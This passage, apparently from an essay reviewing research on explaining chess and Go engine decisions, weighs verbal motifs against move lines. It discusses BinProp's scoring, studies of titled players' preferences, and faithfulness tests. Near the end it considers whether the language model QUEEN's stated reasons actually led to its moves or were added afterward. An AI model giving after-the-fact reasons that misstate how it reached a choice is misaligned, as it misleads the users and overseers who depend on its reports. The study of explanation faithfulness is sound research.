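The scores are hard to interpret in absolute terms. Tossing a coin for every position would average about 35 per cent, because it would usually get a few of each kind right, whereas a motif that gives the same answer for all 24 positions scores zero. Some of BinProp's advantage might therefore come from motifs whose answers vary more between similar boards. Press and Golubev have other evidence that the score measures something useful. They built simple evaluators from sets of ten motifs, and the evaluators built from higher-scoring sets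 agreed more often with Stockfish about which continuation was better, with a correlation of 0.66.

The evidence from people is weaker. The fifteen titled players preferred BinProp's explanations in 59.9 per cent of choices, but the uncertainty interval includes an even split. Two players who judged the same pair of explanations agreed only 63 per cent of the time. On questions where the players were unanimous, they preferred BinProp in 74.6 per cent of choices, but that interval also includes 50 per cent. If titled players disagree this much about which explanation is better, their preferences are only a rough guide to what would help a student.

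A motif can also generalise because it is vague. Of Fable 5's 20 motifs, 19 combine several ideas. For example, "concrete target" can apply because of a profitable capture, a weak pawn, an advanced passed pawn or an attack on the king. A student told that White has a concrete target still has to work out which of these it is.

A teacher could check whether a move depends on a weak pawn by removing the pawn and seeing whether the move still works. The phrase "weak pawn" helps the student see which feature of the line to look for in other games, and the line shows what the phrase means on this board. The student can also test a line by looking for a better reply, but a claim like "White has more active pieces" is much harder to test unless somebody turns it into a program, as BinProp does.

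None of these experiments compared words with good wordless teaching. A fair test would give one group a teacher's chosen lines and changed positions, a second group a stated rule, and a third group both. All three would then play new positions, including some where the rule fails. Press and Golubev mention work by Cui and others that comes close to one part of this test. In that work, people try to use a chess program's written plans against replies the plans did not cover.

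### Whether words and lines share a limit

Press and Golubev state that their score does not test whether a motif matches the chess program's internal reasoning. It could hardly do so, because BinProp uses only positions and Stockfish's evaluations of them. "The opponent's pieces have few safe squares" might be true after every good continuation even if nothing in Stockfish counts safe squares. A motif with a perfect score could therefore justify a move without faithfully explaining why Stockfish chose it.

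A line that a teacher picks for a student has the same limit. A line from the program's own search has a slightly better claim to explain the move, because the program examined those positions and they contributed to its choice, usually along with hundreds of others. Words that a second program writes afterwards have no connection to that choice unless somebody builds one.

But lines can't show how the program chose a move. The most faithful short account of KataGo's move at Q5 was that the policy strongly favoured it and the search left the choice unchanged. No sequence of stones could express that. Words can describe the process that produced a move, though they can also describe it incorrectly.

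Bhaskar and colleagues checked QUEEN for one kind of misreporting, in which the language model repeats the chess network's choice and attaches a reason. In 1,000 positions with at least five moves of nearly equal value, QUEEN's choice differed from the network's 538 times, so it does not simply copy the network.

This doesn't show that QUEEN's stated reasons led to its choices. In the sample explanation, the promotion appears before any reason for it. A language model writes from left to right, so the written reasons came too late to affect that move. They might describe a calculation made before the first word, such as the look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues found in an Lc0 network. They might equally be the sort of text that followed similar moves in training.

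Researchers could test whether a program's verbal explanation reflects how it chose its move by intervening in the network's computation, as they did with Lc0. They could change the network's activations for the square on which a threat depends and see whether both the move and the sentence about the threat disappear. If the move changed but the sentence stayed, the sentence would not be describing what produced the move. The same intervention would test a displayed line of moves.
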